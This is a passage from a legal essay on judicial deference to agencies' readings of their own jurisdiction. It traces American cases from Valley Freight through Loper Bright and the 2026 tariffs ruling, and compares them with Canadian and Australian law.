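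The ICC ruled on this point in a related case in July 1988, four months after the Third Circuit heard argument. It decided that a short haul inside a terminal was enough, because the containers traveled on public roads just before or after it. The judges wrote that "one might reasonably prefer" Valley's reading if the question were new, but they accepted the ICC's reading because it was reasonable and Congress had not addressed the matter. Joint routes had long been valid even when one carrier's part was tiny, and courts already read "interstate" to cover a truck that never left its state, as long as its goods were on a longer journey.

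On de novo review, Valley might well have won the argument about the filing, but it might still have had to pay, because the trial judge had also held that it owed the charges under its contract with the carrier.

The Third Circuit recognized that the question was jurisdictional. Valley had asked the trial judge to refer the issue to the ICC, under a doctrine that lets courts send an agency questions within its field. The appeals court thought the judge was right to refuse, partly because Valley had asked less than a month before trial, but mainly because the doctrine assumes that the agency has jurisdiction. It found "no support" for letting the ICC determine its own jurisdiction first. Later in the opinion, it deferred to the ICC's determination of its own jurisdiction. These positions are compatible, since who answers a question first and how much weight the answer gets are separate issues.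 But they show that after judges identify a question as jurisdictional, they still have to decide how to treat it.

In *The Rest is Silence*, Adler and Sales distinguished disputes over whether an agency has a power at all, how far the power extends, and whether the facts that trigger it exist. They opposed deference to the agency on the existence and scope of a power, even when the agency was disclaiming jurisdiction, but supported it on the triggering facts.

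*Valley Freight* is hard to classify under this scheme. The meaning of "on a public highway" seems to be a question of scope, but whether these hauls were closely enough connected with the highways looks more like a triggering fact. The Third Circuit called the problem "extremely fact-specific". So two people could agree the case was about jurisdiction, accept everything Adler and Sales recommended, and still disagree about deference.

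### A delivery of steel

In *Northern Illinois Steel Supply Co. v. Secretary of Labor* (2002), the Seventh Circuit took the opposite approach to deference. In January 1999, a federal mine inspector at a limestone quarry in Romeoville, Illinois, saw a man standing without a safety line on a truckload of steel, about six feet above the ground, guiding a crane's hook into the chain around the load. The inspector thought the man was a miner, but he was a driver for the company that had sold the steel to the quarry. The inspector cited the company under the federal mine safety law.

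That law applied to mine operators, which Congress had defined to include "any independent contractor performing services or construction" at a mine. The company argued that it was only a vendor completing a sale. The Secretary of Labor asked the court to defer to the agency's view that the law covered the company, and quoted Scalia's 1988 concurrence. The judges acknowledged that several other circuits deferred to agencies on jurisdiction, but they followed their own precedents and reviewed the question de novo. They did not explain why that was the better rule.

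The Seventh Circuit ruled for the company because it thought the steel deliveries were too minor to count as services at a mine. The drivers came once or twice a week, stayed for 20 to 30 minutes, and helped attach the load to the crane on perhaps 10 to 15 percent of their visits. The court saw no difference between these deliveries and those of a parcel company. Other appeals courts had applied the law to a firm that maintained a mine's elevators and to a manufacturer whose representative helped repair mining equipment.

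The court relied on what it called the plain language of the statute, so the agency might also have lost at step one of Chevron. But Congress had not defined "services", and both an administrative judge and the review commission had read the word to cover the driver's work. A deferential court could easily have called the word ambiguous and upheld the citation.

### Rules and results elsewhere

In other circuits, the rule on deference did not reliably predict who won. Lawyers usually counted the Fifth Circuit as deferential because of *Texas v. United States* (2007), a dispute over gambling on tribal land. Federal law let tribes open casinos under agreements with their states, and let a tribe sue a state that would not negotiate in good faith. After the Supreme Court held in 1996 that states could block such lawsuits, the Department of the Interior issued regulations allowing it to approve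 casinos without a state's agreement. Texas objected when the Kickapoo tribe applied. The Fifth Circuit used the Chevron framework to decide whether the department had this power, but struck down the regulations.

The Tenth Circuit endorsed deference on jurisdiction in *Hydro Resources v. EPA* (2010), but it did not defer to the EPA in that case. The EPA had to determine whether some land in New Mexico was "Indian country", a term in a criminal statute that the agency did not administer. The court ruled against the EPA by six votes to five.

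The Federal Circuit refused to defer to agencies on their own jurisdiction, but most of the decisions that lawyers cited for this involved an unusual kind of agency. *Bolton v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (1998) concerned a board that hears federal employees' appeals against dismissals and demotions. The Federal Circuit repeated its rule in 2003, in the case of a postal worker whose employer had moved him to an automation section at the same pay and grade. He argued that the move was part of a reduction in force, but the board dismissed his appeal for lack of jurisdiction. A board like this has jurisdiction in much the same sense as a court, because it needs power to hear a case before it can decide who is right. Scalia accepted that the line was real for courts, so a rule for tribunals does not show that judges could apply the line to an agency that writes regulations.

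In *City of Arlington v. Federal Communications Commission*, which went to the Fifth Circuit, the cities challenged the FCC's procedure as well as its authority. The FCC had set deadlines for every local government in the country through a declaratory ruling, which is a form of adjudication, instead of following the usual steps for making a regulation. The judges had "serious doubts" about this, because the deadlines affected everyone and did not resolve any particular dispute. They left the question open because they found that any mistake was harmless. The FCC had published the industry's petition, the cities had been able to comment, and the judges knew of no argument in the lawsuit that the agency had not already considered.

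The court did not apply that reasoning to the FCC's authority. If Congress had barred the agency from implementing the provision, the deadlines would have been invalid even if the procedures were fair. The court therefore attached different consequences to an error of method and a lack of power, which is what a defender of the line needs to show. But that difference does not extend to every question about how an agency acts. An unreasonable reading of "reasonable period of time" would also have made the deadlines invalid, just as a lack of power would.

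### The broadcast flag

The D.C. Circuit, which hears more challenges to federal regulations than any other appeals court, was inconsistent about whether to defer to agencies on the scope of their own jurisdiction. In *Oklahoma Natural Gas Co. v. FERC* (1994), it deferred to FERC's view of its jurisdiction over natural gas. Its best-known decision against an agency on this question was *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005). Lawyers could also cite Eighth Circuit decisions for either position.

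In 2003 the FCC ordered manufacturers to make digital television equipment that recognized a "broadcast flag", a code that broadcasters could embed in a program to restrict copying and redistribution. The rule would have applied to equipment made after July 1, 2005. The agency feared that broadcasters would withhold valuable programs if viewers could easily share them over the internet. Library and consumer groups sued, arguing that Congress had not given the FCC this power.

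No statute mentioned the flag, so the FCC relied on its ancillary jurisdiction. This is an implied power to regulate matters within the Communications Act's general subject when doing so helps the agency carry out its assigned duties. The Act covers communication by wire and radio, which it defines to include "apparatus" incidental to transmission. The FCC reasoned that a television is such an apparatus, so it could regulate what televisions do with a program.

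The court disagreed because the flag had no effect until the broadcast was over. A communication by radio includes a television receiving a program, but not a device that copies the program afterward. The judges added that the FCC had never claimed such broad power over receivers in its seven decades. When Congress wanted particular features in televisions, it had passed specific laws, such as a 1962 act that let the FCC require sets to receive all channels. The FCC argued that it could act because Congress had not forbidden it to, but the court rejected this argument because an agency needs a grant of power.

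The dispute seems to fit Scalia's argument about redescription. The FCC clearly had power over digital broadcasting, so its lawyers could describe the flag as a detail of how digital broadcasting should work, while the libraries could describe it as regulation of computers and video recorders. But the judges had a reason to prefer one description, because the statutory definition tied the apparatus to the transmission.

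The judges may not have needed a separate category of jurisdictional questions. They wrote that the result would be the same at either step of Chevron, because an agency gets no deference where Congress has not delegated authority to it. Roberts later made a similar argument. Scalia could also accept the result, as an ordinary case of an agency exceeding its statute. The decision is good evidence that courts can tell when an agency has exceeded its power, but neither side disputed that.

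The D.C. Circuit had still not settled on a rule in 2012, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Chevron Deference and Jurisdictional Questions* (2012) shows in its account of *AKM LLC v. Secretary of Labor*. The Labor Department wanted to fine an employer for failing to record workplace injuries, even though the time limit for bringing such a case seemed to have passed. The department argued that a failure to record an injury was a continuing violation, and that the court should defer to this view if the time limit was ambiguous. The judges found the statute clear, ruled against the department, and left the question of deference open.

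Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed with the result but wrote separately about deference. She thought it obvious that a court should not defer to an agency about the court's power to review it. On the agency's jurisdiction, she argued that courts had come to infer delegated authority from mere ambiguity, and that "more should be required".

The blog post's author, who had also co-written *The Rest is Silence*, treated the time limit as a limit on the agency's power. That classification is debatable because the time limit determines when an agency may bring a case against someone it undoubtedly regulates, and the Supreme Court had held in *Brock v. Pierce County* that a different kind of deadline did not take away an agency's power to act. The post therefore points to a disagreement about what counts as jurisdictional, but the Third and Seventh Circuits' decisions do not.

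### The Supreme Court's mixed signals

The Supreme Court contributed to the confusion. Its clearest statement for deference came in *NLRB v. City Disposal Systems* (1984), three months before *Chevron*. An employer had fired a driver for refusing to drive a truck because he believed its brakes were faulty. Federal law protected workers' "concerted activities", and the National Labor Relations Board read that to cover a single worker who relied on a right in his union's contract. The employer argued that the Board deserved no deference because the reach of the law was a jurisdictional question. The Court replied in a footnote that it had never recognized such an exception, and upheld the Board's reading.

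Justice Brennan wrote the opinion in *City Disposal* four years before he opposed deference on jurisdiction in *Mississippi Power*. He could have reconciled the two by saying that "concerted activities" defined a right that the Board administered, whereas the clause in the Federal Power Act was meant to limit FERC's authority. But the employer's lawyers had called the question in *City Disposal* jurisdictional, and the meaning of "concerted activities" did determine which workers the Board could protect. If both of Brennan's opinions are right, judges have to consider the purpose of each provision, whether or not a party calls the question jurisdictional.

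In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Schor* (1986), a customer filed a complaint against his broker with the commission, and the broker counterclaimed for money the customer owed. The commission's regulations allowed it to hear counterclaims arising from the same transactions. The Supreme Court gave considerable weight to the commission's view of its own jurisdiction, and the Third Circuit relied on this two years later in *Valley Freight*. But the Justices also concluded for themselves that Congress had delegated authority to the commission to decide which counterclaims it would hear. *Schor* is therefore consistent with both Roberts's approach and Scalia's.

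Two 1990 decisions pointed the other way. In *Adams Fruit*, the case about injured farmworkers, the Court wrote that an agency may not "bootstrap itself into an area in which it has no ...". *Dole v. United Steelworkers* concerned the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal agencies' demands for paperwork. OMB had blocked parts of a Labor Department rule that required employers to tell workers about hazardous chemicals. Seven Justices held that OMB's power covered rules that make people give information to the government, but not rules that make them give it to each other. They did not defer to OMB because they found the statute clear. Justice White, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissented and would have deferred to OMB even though the dispute concerned its jurisdiction.

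The Court avoided the issue again in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999). It agreed with the Federal Trade Commission that the agency had jurisdiction over a nonprofit association of dentists. Because the Court found this to be the better reading of the statute, it had no need to defer to the agency.

In *City of Arlington*, Scalia cited a series of earlier decisions as proof that the Court had long deferred to agencies on jurisdiction. Merrill replied in *Step Zero After City of Arlington* that most of them had never discussed the distinction between jurisdictional and other questions. This criticism is fair, because a court that applies *Chevron* without hearing an argument about jurisdiction has not rejected that argument. But the lack of discussion also gives Scalia some support, because the losing side in those cases had good reason to say that jurisdiction was at stake and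 would probably have done so more often if the line were easy to see.

### What the split proves

Much of the split was only about deference. The Third and Seventh Circuits both had to interpret an undefined phrase that determined which businesses an agency could regulate. Both treated the question as jurisdictional without apparent difficulty, but they disagreed about how to review the agency's answer. Their agreement that the question was jurisdictional counts slightly against the claim that the line is a mirage.

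The government's response to the cities' request for Supreme Court review is better evidence of disagreement about the category. The government conceded that the appeals courts were divided, but denied that the wireless case conflicted directly with the Seventh and Federal Circuits' decisions. According to the cities' reply, the government argued that the FCC's interpretation did not involve the agency's jurisdiction "to make rules or adjudicate particular disputes" and affected only its authority to guide the courts. The cities called this "a distinction without a difference", because the FCC had instructed local governments to comply with the statute as the agency interpreted it. The parties therefore disagreed about whether the dispute was jurisdictional in the sense that those two circuits had used.

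Reported decisions probably understate this kind of disagreement, because judges usually discuss whether a question is jurisdictional only when a party raises the point. The same sort of dispute over who counts as an operator or what counts as a source of pollution might get de novo review in one case and deference in another because only one of the lawyers objected. That would be a serious problem for a rule based on the line, even if judges classified every question correctly when asked.

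Researchers could also use the split to test Scalia's prediction that challengers would call every question jurisdictional. That label gave challengers an advantage in the Seventh Circuit but not in the Fifth. If he was right, challengers in the Seventh should have raised jurisdiction more often and in weaker cases. A few leading decisions are not enough to show whether they did.

Courts' classifications also reveal little about what Congress wanted. The closest evidence comes from *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2013), a survey in which Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman asked 137 congressional staff members what kinds of gaps they meant agencies to fill. Ninety-nine percent included the details of implementing a statute, but only 28 percent included major policy questions. This supports the view that Congress does not treat every ambiguity as a delegation. But the staff were distinguishing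 questions by importance, and a jurisdictional question can be minor, such as whether a steel vendor's driver performs services at a quarry.

### Canada gives up the category

Canada is a better test of whether courts can apply the line, because its judges agreed for many years on its consequences. Courts would defer to agencies and tribunals on most questions of law within their field but review jurisdictional questions for correctness, which is close to American de novo review. The remaining difficulty was deciding which questions were jurisdictional.

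In 1979, the Supreme Court of Canada reviewed a labor board's ruling on whether managers could do the work of striking employees at government liquor stores. Justice Dickson warned courts not to be "alert to brand as jurisdictional" questions that were only doubtfully so. In *Dunsmuir v. New Brunswick* (2008), the Court kept correctness review for "true" questions of jurisdiction, which it defined narrowly as questions about whether a tribunal's statute gave it authority to decide a particular matter.

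The narrow definition did not settle which questions were jurisdictional. In a 2011 case, Alberta's privacy commissioner had 90 days to complete an inquiry unless he extended the period, which he did only long after the 90 days had passed. The Alberta Teachers' Association argued that he had lost the power to continue. One could call this a question of jurisdiction, since it determined whether he could decide the case, or a question about procedure in a case he clearly had authority to hear. The Supreme Court of Canada chose deference. Justice Rothstein observed that the Court had not found a true question of jurisdiction since 2008. He doubted that the category was useful but did not abolish it.

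The Supreme Court of Canada abolished the separate category of jurisdictional questions in *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019). It explained that no clear markers separated these questions from others about an agency's statute. In theory, a challenger can describe any objection as jurisdictional, because every objection is about whether the agency had authority to do what it did. The Court had tried to make the distinction work before abandoning it, and its reasons are very close to Scalia's.

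The Canadian judges also answered the fear that agencies would enlarge their own powers. They thought reasonableness review could prevent this, because an agency's reading has to fit the words of its statute, and precise words leave it little room. They applied that review to the case of Alexander Vavilov, who was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false identities. An official had cancelled his certificate of citizenship, relying on an exception for the children of foreign governments' representatives and employees. The Court held that it was unreasonable to read the exception as covering him, because it applied only to children whose parents had diplomatic privileges and immunities.

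The Court did, however, keep correctness review for disputes over the boundary between two administrative bodies, because people cannot obey conflicting orders from both. A judge can recognize such a dispute by checking whether two bodies have a claim to the same matter, without needing a theory of jurisdiction. *Valley Freight* might have qualified as such a dispute, since a ruling for the ICC took the route away from the Federal Maritime Commission.

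Courts also continued to decide questions about agencies' power under names other than jurisdiction. On the same day as *Vavilov*, the Court decided a dispute about advertisements during the Super Bowl. Canada's broadcasting regulator could require companies to carry particular programming services "on such terms and conditions" as it thought appropriate. It used this power to stop them from replacing the American advertisements with Canadian ones during the game. The majority held that this power allowed the regulator to impose conditions only as part of an order to carry a service.

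The regulator thought the question was about how to use its power, but the majority thought it was about a limit on that power. Parliament had provided for an appeal to the courts on questions of law or jurisdiction, so the judges decided both kinds of question for themselves and did not have to classify this one to choose the standard of review. Canada's experience is therefore strong evidence against using the line to decide when to defer, but weaker evidence that limits on an agency's power never differ from instructions about how to use it.

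### Australia keeps jurisdictional error

Australian courts still depend on the distinction, but for a different purpose. They decide questions of law for themselves, jurisdictional or not, and in *Corporation of the City of Enfield v. Development Assessment Commission* (2000) the High Court, the country's highest court, declined to adopt *Chevron* deference. The distinction matters because a jurisdictional error generally makes a decision invalid, and legislatures cannot stop the courts from correcting it. The Constitution guarantees the High Court's power to issue certain orders against federal officers, and judges have built much of this area of law on that guarantee.

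The leading case on state law is *Kirk v. Industrial Court of New South Wales* (2010). The manager of a farm owned by Graeme Kirk's company died when he drove an all-terrain vehicle off a road and down a steep slope. A specialist court convicted Kirk and the company of workplace safety offenses. The High Court found that the charges had not identified what Kirk and the company should have done to prevent the accident. It also found that the prosecution had called Kirk as a witness at his own trial, which the rules of evidence did not allow even though he had agreed to testify.

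The High Court held that both mistakes were jurisdictional. It quashed the convictions and ruled that a state parliament could not take away its supreme court's power to correct such errors. Nobody doubted that the specialist court could try workplace safety cases, but the High Court reasoned that the specialist court had no power to try them without following the rules of evidence. Calling the wrong witness was therefore a jurisdictional error, which means that in Australia such an error can be about how to proceed.

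The judges wrote that it was neither necessary nor possible to mark the "metes and bounds" of jurisdictional error. They also quoted the American scholar Louis Jaffe, who thought that the word "jurisdiction" simply expresses how grave an error is. The usual defense of the line in the United States, by contrast, relies on judges' ability to recognize questions about the reach of an agency's power.

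Australian law also supports part of Scalia's comparison between courts and agencies. In *Craig v. South Australia* (1995), the High Court said that a lower court can usually make a mistake of law without exceeding its jurisdiction, because deciding legal questions is part of its job. An administrative tribunal generally has no authority to settle the law, so it exceeds its power if it misunderstands a legal question in a way that affects its decision. Most serious errors of law by agencies are therefore jurisdictional, so the distinction between jurisdictional and other legal errors matters less for agencies than for courts.

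Later decisions have narrowed the category of jurisdictional error by asking whether the error mattered. *LPDT v. Minister for Immigration* (2024) involved a man who had lost his visa after criminal convictions. A tribunal misapplied a binding ministerial direction when it refused to restore the visa. The High Court held that an error of this kind is usually jurisdictional only if the decision could realistically have been different without it. The man met that test and won his appeal. Australian judges use the test to decide whether an error is jurisdictional, whereas the Fifth Circuit had asked a similar question about the FCC's procedure to decide whether a mistake of method was harmless.

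## The line after the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference

American judges separated jurisdictional questions from other questions of interpretation mainly to decide when to defer to agencies, so the distinction lost much of its purpose when the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, whether the dispute is about an agency's power or how the agency uses it. But in the majority opinion, Chief Justice Roberts also accepted that Congress can leave choices to agencies, and told judges to determine the limits of that discretion.

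### The herring boats

*Loper Bright* was about who pays for observers on fishing boats. Federal law lets the National Marine Fisheries Service require boats to carry people who collect data for managing the fishery. Congress expressly made three groups of vessels, including foreign ones, cover the cost, but it did not mention boats that fish for Atlantic herring. In 2020 the agency approved a rule requiring many herring boats to hire their own observers. It estimated the cost at up to $710 a day, which could reduce an owner's annual returns by up to 20 percent.

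Several family businesses sued. Two of the three appeals judges in the D.C. Circuit thought the statute left some doubt and deferred to the agency. The third, Judge Walker, thought Congress had denied the agency the power to charge the industry by providing for payment in other fisheries but not in this one. Lawyers could have described the dispute as about whether the agency may charge the industry at all, or about how it runs an observer program that it plainly may run. After *City of Arlington*, the standard of review was the same under either description.

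The Supreme Court had agreed to consider only whether to keep *Chevron*, so it did not decide who should pay for the observers. Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts to decide all relevant questions of law. The Act calls for deference on findings of fact and policy but does not mention it for legal questions. He reasoned that every statute has a best reading, which a court must find, and that no other reading is permissible. Ambiguity often results from oversight or the limits of language, so it does not show that Congress wanted the agency to resolve it. Judges may still give an agency's view the weaker *Skidmore* respect, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed and has kept to it.

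### Boundaries and choices

Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress gave the agency discretion. Roberts mentioned statutes that let an agency define a term, such as a wage law that exempts workers who provide "companionship services", as the Secretary of Labor defines them. Other statutes let an agency fill in the details of a scheme, or limit the agency only by a flexible phrase, as when Congress told the EPA to regulate certain power plants if it finds this "appropriate and necessary".

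When a statute delegates discretion to an agency, a court has to determine the limits of that discretion and then check that the agency engaged in reasoned decisionmaking within them. The agency must have considered the relevant evidence and given an explanation that supports its choice. If the FCC may set time limits for zoning boards, a judge would ask whether it had good reasons for choosing 90 days, even if the judge would have preferred 120.

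Judges therefore still need a line between disputes over the limits of a delegation, where the agency's view can only inform them, and disputes over a choice within those limits, where the agency's view prevails as long as the agency reasoned properly. *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright* (Hickman and Wildermuth, 2025) presents this as the latest of several attempts to separate interpretation from policymaking. The test under *Chevron* was whether the statute was ambiguous, and now it is whether Congress delegated the choice.

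Roberts took the phrase about fixing boundaries from Monaghan's *Marbury and the Administrative State* (1983), published the year before *Chevron*. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), the Supreme Court declared that courts have the duty to say what the law is, which seems to rule out deference to agencies. Monaghan answered, in a passage quoted in *Legislating Chevron*, that a judge who defers has concluded that the agency received some power to make law. The judge still fulfills the duty to say what the law is by deciding that the law lets the agency choose.

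Roberts had quoted the phrase in his 2013 dissent, adding that courts cannot hand this task to the agency. Scalia's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court cited the same article for a different remark, that an agency applying the law also formulates it whenever it elaborates a statutory standard. Monaghan could consistently hold both views. An agency that defines a "reasonable" time as 90 days is making law, and a court can ask whether Congress allowed it to. But if every application of a power also helps define that power, a judge will find it hard to know when its boundaries have been fixed.

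### The new line compared with the old one

Scalia's imaginary Common Carrier Act helps test whether the two lines are the same. Scalia would have deferred to the agency on whether its rule could reach internet providers and high prices. After *Loper Bright*, a court would probably decide for itself whether an internet provider is a common carrier. If the agency had power over prices, the court might well let it set the $25 limit on monthly fees. It is harder to say whether the agency has that power, because a judge could treat the inclusion of prices as part of the meaning of "unreasonable" or as a choice that the word leaves open.

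This is close to the division of labor that defenders of the jurisdictional line wanted, partly because of how Congress writes statutes. Congress tends to use nouns for the people and activities an agency may regulate, and adjectives for how far the agency may go. *Discretion Is Not (Chevron) Deference* (2024) recounts that Brett Kavanaugh, before he joined the Supreme Court, argued that judges should interpret specific terms such as "stationary source" themselves but defer on open-ended ones such as "reasonable" or "feasible". A court that interprets the nouns itself and leaves the adjectives to the agency will often draw a line close to Herz's definition of a jurisdictional question.

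The new line can still diverge from Herz's, because Congress can let an agency define a term that determines whom a statute covers. Which home-care workers fall outside the wage law is a question about persons, so Herz would call it jurisdictional, but the Labor Department may answer it because Congress told the department to define the terms. Congress can also prescribe a method, such as requiring an agency to proceed case by case, and a court must then enforce that requirement as a limit. The new line depends on what Congress assigned to whom, so it is closer to Roberts's 2013 argument than to any test based on the subject of the question.

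*Gray v. Powell* (1941) also divides the questions differently from the jurisdictional tests. A railroad burned coal from mines it had arrangements with, and the agency found that it was not a "producer" of that coal. The Supreme Court accepted this finding because Congress had left that determination to the agency. But the Justices decided for themselves whether "other disposal" of coal covered a transaction in which nobody transferred title. Stephenson (2026) wants courts to use the *Gray* approach to find implicit delegations, with no deference on questions that a judge can answer by analyzing the text or structure in the abstract. Under this proposal, the agency might well have won the case about the steel driver at the Illinois quarry, even though the dispute was about whom the mine safety law covered.

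Roberts described the deference in *Gray* as limited to decisions closely tied to particular facts, and noted that the Court had never applied it consistently. *Can There Still Be “Implicit Delegation After Loper Bright”?*, an essay by the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation, objects that Stephenson's proposal would revive the idea that ambiguity is a kind of delegation. The foundation would allow deference only where Congress expressly gave the agency discretion or limited judicial review. That rule would be easier to apply, but it is hard to reconcile with Roberts's own examples, since a statute that directs an agency to do what is "appropriate" does not expressly mention discretion.

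The wireless dispute would be difficult under any of these approaches. "Reasonable" is one of the flexible words Roberts mentioned, but in his examples Congress was addressing an agency, while the wireless statute addresses cities and sends most disputes to the courts. A judge could conclude that any discretion the word grants belongs to zoning boards, subject to court review, and not to the FCC.

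Hickman and Wildermuth propose that the standard of review depend on the grant of rulemaking power. Courts would apply restrained review to rules made under a specific grant, or under a hybrid of specific and general grants, and independent judgment to rules made under a general power to carry out a statute. The FCC relied on section 201(b), which looks like a general power, so its 90-day deadline might get only *Skidmore* respect. Scalia, by contrast, treated the breadth of that section as the reason to defer.

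### What remains of City of Arlington

The holding of *City of Arlington* could not survive without the *Chevron* framework, but the FCC's victory in that case is more secure. Roberts wrote that the Court was not calling into question earlier decisions that had relied on *Chevron*, so the agency's 2009 time limits did not automatically become invalid. Sohoni (2025) observes in *Chevron's Legacy* that no Justice objected to this, though she thinks it uncertain how long the protection will last.

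Much of Scalia's reasoning also survives. He had written that the question for a court is always whether the agency stayed within its statutory authority. In 2024 Roberts called *Chevron* at best a distraction from "the question that matters", whether the statute authorizes the agency's action. Both men applied the same rule to questions of power and questions of method. But Roberts also wrote that the scope of an agency's own power is "perhaps the occasion on which abdication in favor of the agency is least appropriate". He evidently thought he could recognize such questions, though he did not give them a separate standard of review.

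Scalia's argument about redescription also applies to the new line. Challengers now gain by saying that a question concerns the boundary of a delegation, as they used to gain by calling it jurisdictional. A judge has to decide how generally to describe the question before knowing how strictly to review a rule such as the FCC's on when the clock restarts.

Challengers therefore still have an incentive to play the "jurisdictional card." That incentive may be stronger now, since a challenger who persuades a judge that a question concerns the boundary of an agency's power gets independent review on any subject. An agency has the opposite incentive, to present a doubtful claim of power as a choice within a power it already has.

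### How much room agencies have

Adrian Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, argued in *Chevron By Any Other Name*, published in The New Digest, that the Court had recreated much of *Chevron* in the opinion that overruled it. He used an example from Justice Kagan's dissent, in which Congress told two agencies to reduce aircraft noise over Grand Canyon National Park enough to provide for "substantial restoration of the natural quiet". Under *Chevron*, a court could have called those words ambiguous and deferred to the agencies. Now it can find that Congress left the agencies to decide how quiet the park should be, and for how many hours a day, with the same result.

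Vermeule also doubted that judges can separate interpretation from policymaking, because an agency that picks a number of quiet hours is doing both. He is probably right, but judges can still apply the new line. They need to know who is entitled to pick the number, and that does not depend on whether they call the choice interpretation or policymaking.

Merrill expected less continuity. *The Demise of Deference* (2024) describes a single step at which courts have the last word, in place of *Chevron*'s two steps. Their tools include giving weight to an agency's early or consistent views, applying the *Skidmore* factors, and asking whether the statute gives the agency discretion to adopt a reasonable interpretation. He thought that how much authority agencies kept would probably depend more on judges' attitudes than on the mechanics of the test. Sohoni quotes his warning that a broad category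 of delegations would restore much of what agencies had lost, while a narrow one would leave them relatively little flexibility. If Merrill is right, two judges could follow *Loper Bright* faithfully and draw the line in different places.

Sunstein had wanted courts to read *Chevron* broadly, but Roberts quoted a 1989 article of his, which said that an ambiguity is "simply not a delegation of law-interpreting power". In *Our Marbury*, Sunstein (2025) predicts that courts will strike down noticeably more agency interpretations and that lower courts will divide more sharply along ideological lines. He also expects litigants to bring more challenges and agencies to adopt fewer adventurous readings. He declined to put a figure on the increase in invalidations. In a draft that Sohoni quotes, he wrote that a rise of 3 or 4 percent in the invalidation rate would be surprisingly small and one of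 30 or 40 percent shockingly large.

The Supreme Court has given lower courts little further help. In *A New Age Dawns on First Street*, Mulvey and Pepson (2026) reviewed how the Justices used *Loper Bright* in the following term, and they think the decision left open how courts should police delegations of discretion.

### Pensions, salaries and hardship

Some delegations have boundaries that are easy to find. During the pandemic, Congress gave relief money to failing pension plans and let the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, which insures pensions, impose "reasonable conditions" on the plans that took it. The agency restricted how plans could count the money when they calculated what a departing employer owed, which left employers, including the bankrupt trucking company Yellow Corporation, owing more. Congress had listed the subjects that the conditions could cover, including the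 liability of departing employers, so the main remaining question was whether the conditions were reasonable. The Third Circuit upheld the regulations in September 2025. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation cites the case as an example of how courts handle express delegations to fill gaps.

In *Mayfield v. Department of Labor* (2024), the Fifth Circuit had to decide a less definite limit on an agency's power. Federal law does not require overtime pay for people who work in an executive, administrative or professional capacity, and it lets the Labor Department define and delimit those terms. The department required a minimum salary for the exemption, and a restaurant owner argued that salary has nothing to do with the capacity in which someone works. The court held that the department could use salary as a sign of the kind of work a person does, but not as a complete substitute for looking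 at the work.

Two months later, a federal trial judge in Texas struck down a newer rule that would have raised the minimum salary in stages from $684 to $1,128 a week. He thought that at the higher level the salary test displaced the test of a person's duties. The size of the minimum would usually be a question of method, but here it became a question of the agency's power once the minimum was high enough. Both courts could state the boundary, though nobody could name the exact dollar amount at which a salary test crosses it.

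In *Moctezuma-Reyes v. Garland* (2024), the Sixth Circuit considered a law that lets some people avoid deportation if it would cause "exceptional and extremely unusual hardship" to close relatives. Judge Thapar did not treat the phrase as a delegation, and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation reads the opinion as requiring an express basis in the text. The phrase is at least as vague as "reasonable conditions", but the pension law, unlike this one, names the agency that may impose the conditions. If courts follow this pattern, they will look for words that assign a choice to an agency, and a vague standard will not be enough.

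### Major questions

The Supreme Court had created something like an exception for jurisdiction before it overruled *Chevron*. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), a tobacco case, the Court applied the Chevron framework but doubted that Congress would have delegated a decision of such economic and political importance so obscurely. In *King v. Burwell* (2015), the Court did not apply the framework because the question was so important. It interpreted the statute itself and agreed with the Internal Revenue Service that people could get tax credits for health insurance bought through a federal marketplace as well as a state one.

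By *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the approach in *King v. Burwell* (2015) had become the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency may exercise an extraordinary power. After *Loper Bright*, the refusal to defer in *King* is no longer unusual, because courts don't defer on ordinary questions either. The demand for clear authorization still matters, because a judge who thinks the best reading of a statute slightly favors the agency might rule against it if the power is large enough.

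The doctrine addresses one reason people wanted a jurisdictional exception: they feared that agencies would find great powers in vague words. But it does not reach minor jurisdictional questions, such as the one about the steel driver. *King* was also an odd case for a jurisdictional exception, because it concerned who could receive a tax credit rather than whom the agency could regulate. Adler, writing for The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), sees a common principle behind the doctrine and the end of *Chevron*: the Court now looks closely at whether Congress actually delegated the power an agency is using.

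### Tariffs as a power or a means

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President "regulate" imports during a declared emergency. President Trump relied on it to impose broad tariffs, citing drug trafficking and trade deficits. The Act gives this power to the President rather than an agency, but the question of interpretation is the same. The government argued that a tariff is one way of regulating imports. The businesses and states that sued said the Act did not authorize tariffs.

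The Federal Circuit held that the Act did not authorize these tariffs, which were "unbounded in scope, amount, and duration" (quoted in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, 2026). This reasoning left open whether the President could impose smaller or temporary ones. The Supreme Court then ruled against the government, by six votes to three, on the broader ground that the Act does not authorize any tariffs.

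Roberts treated taxation as a power separate from regulation. He accepted that taxes can serve regulatory ends, but wrote that "it does not follow that the power to regulate includes the power to tax" (Reason, 2026). He reasoned that when Congress wants to grant both powers, it does so separately and expressly. Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented. Kavanaugh regarded tariffs as a traditional means of regulating imports, like quotas and embargoes.

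The disagreement shows how one act can fit two descriptions. A tariff both taxes goods and regulates their importation, and Roberts did not deny either. He preferred the first description because of the way lawmakers write. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* adds that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. So a court can have a principled reason for choosing one description, but it has to find that reason in the law rather than in the act itself. Scalia could have accepted this as ordinary interpretation of the word "regulate".

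The six Justices in the majority agreed about the text, but according to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026), they disagreed about the role of the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on it. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough to find the limit of even a vast power.

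### Ultra vires claims after NRC v. Texas

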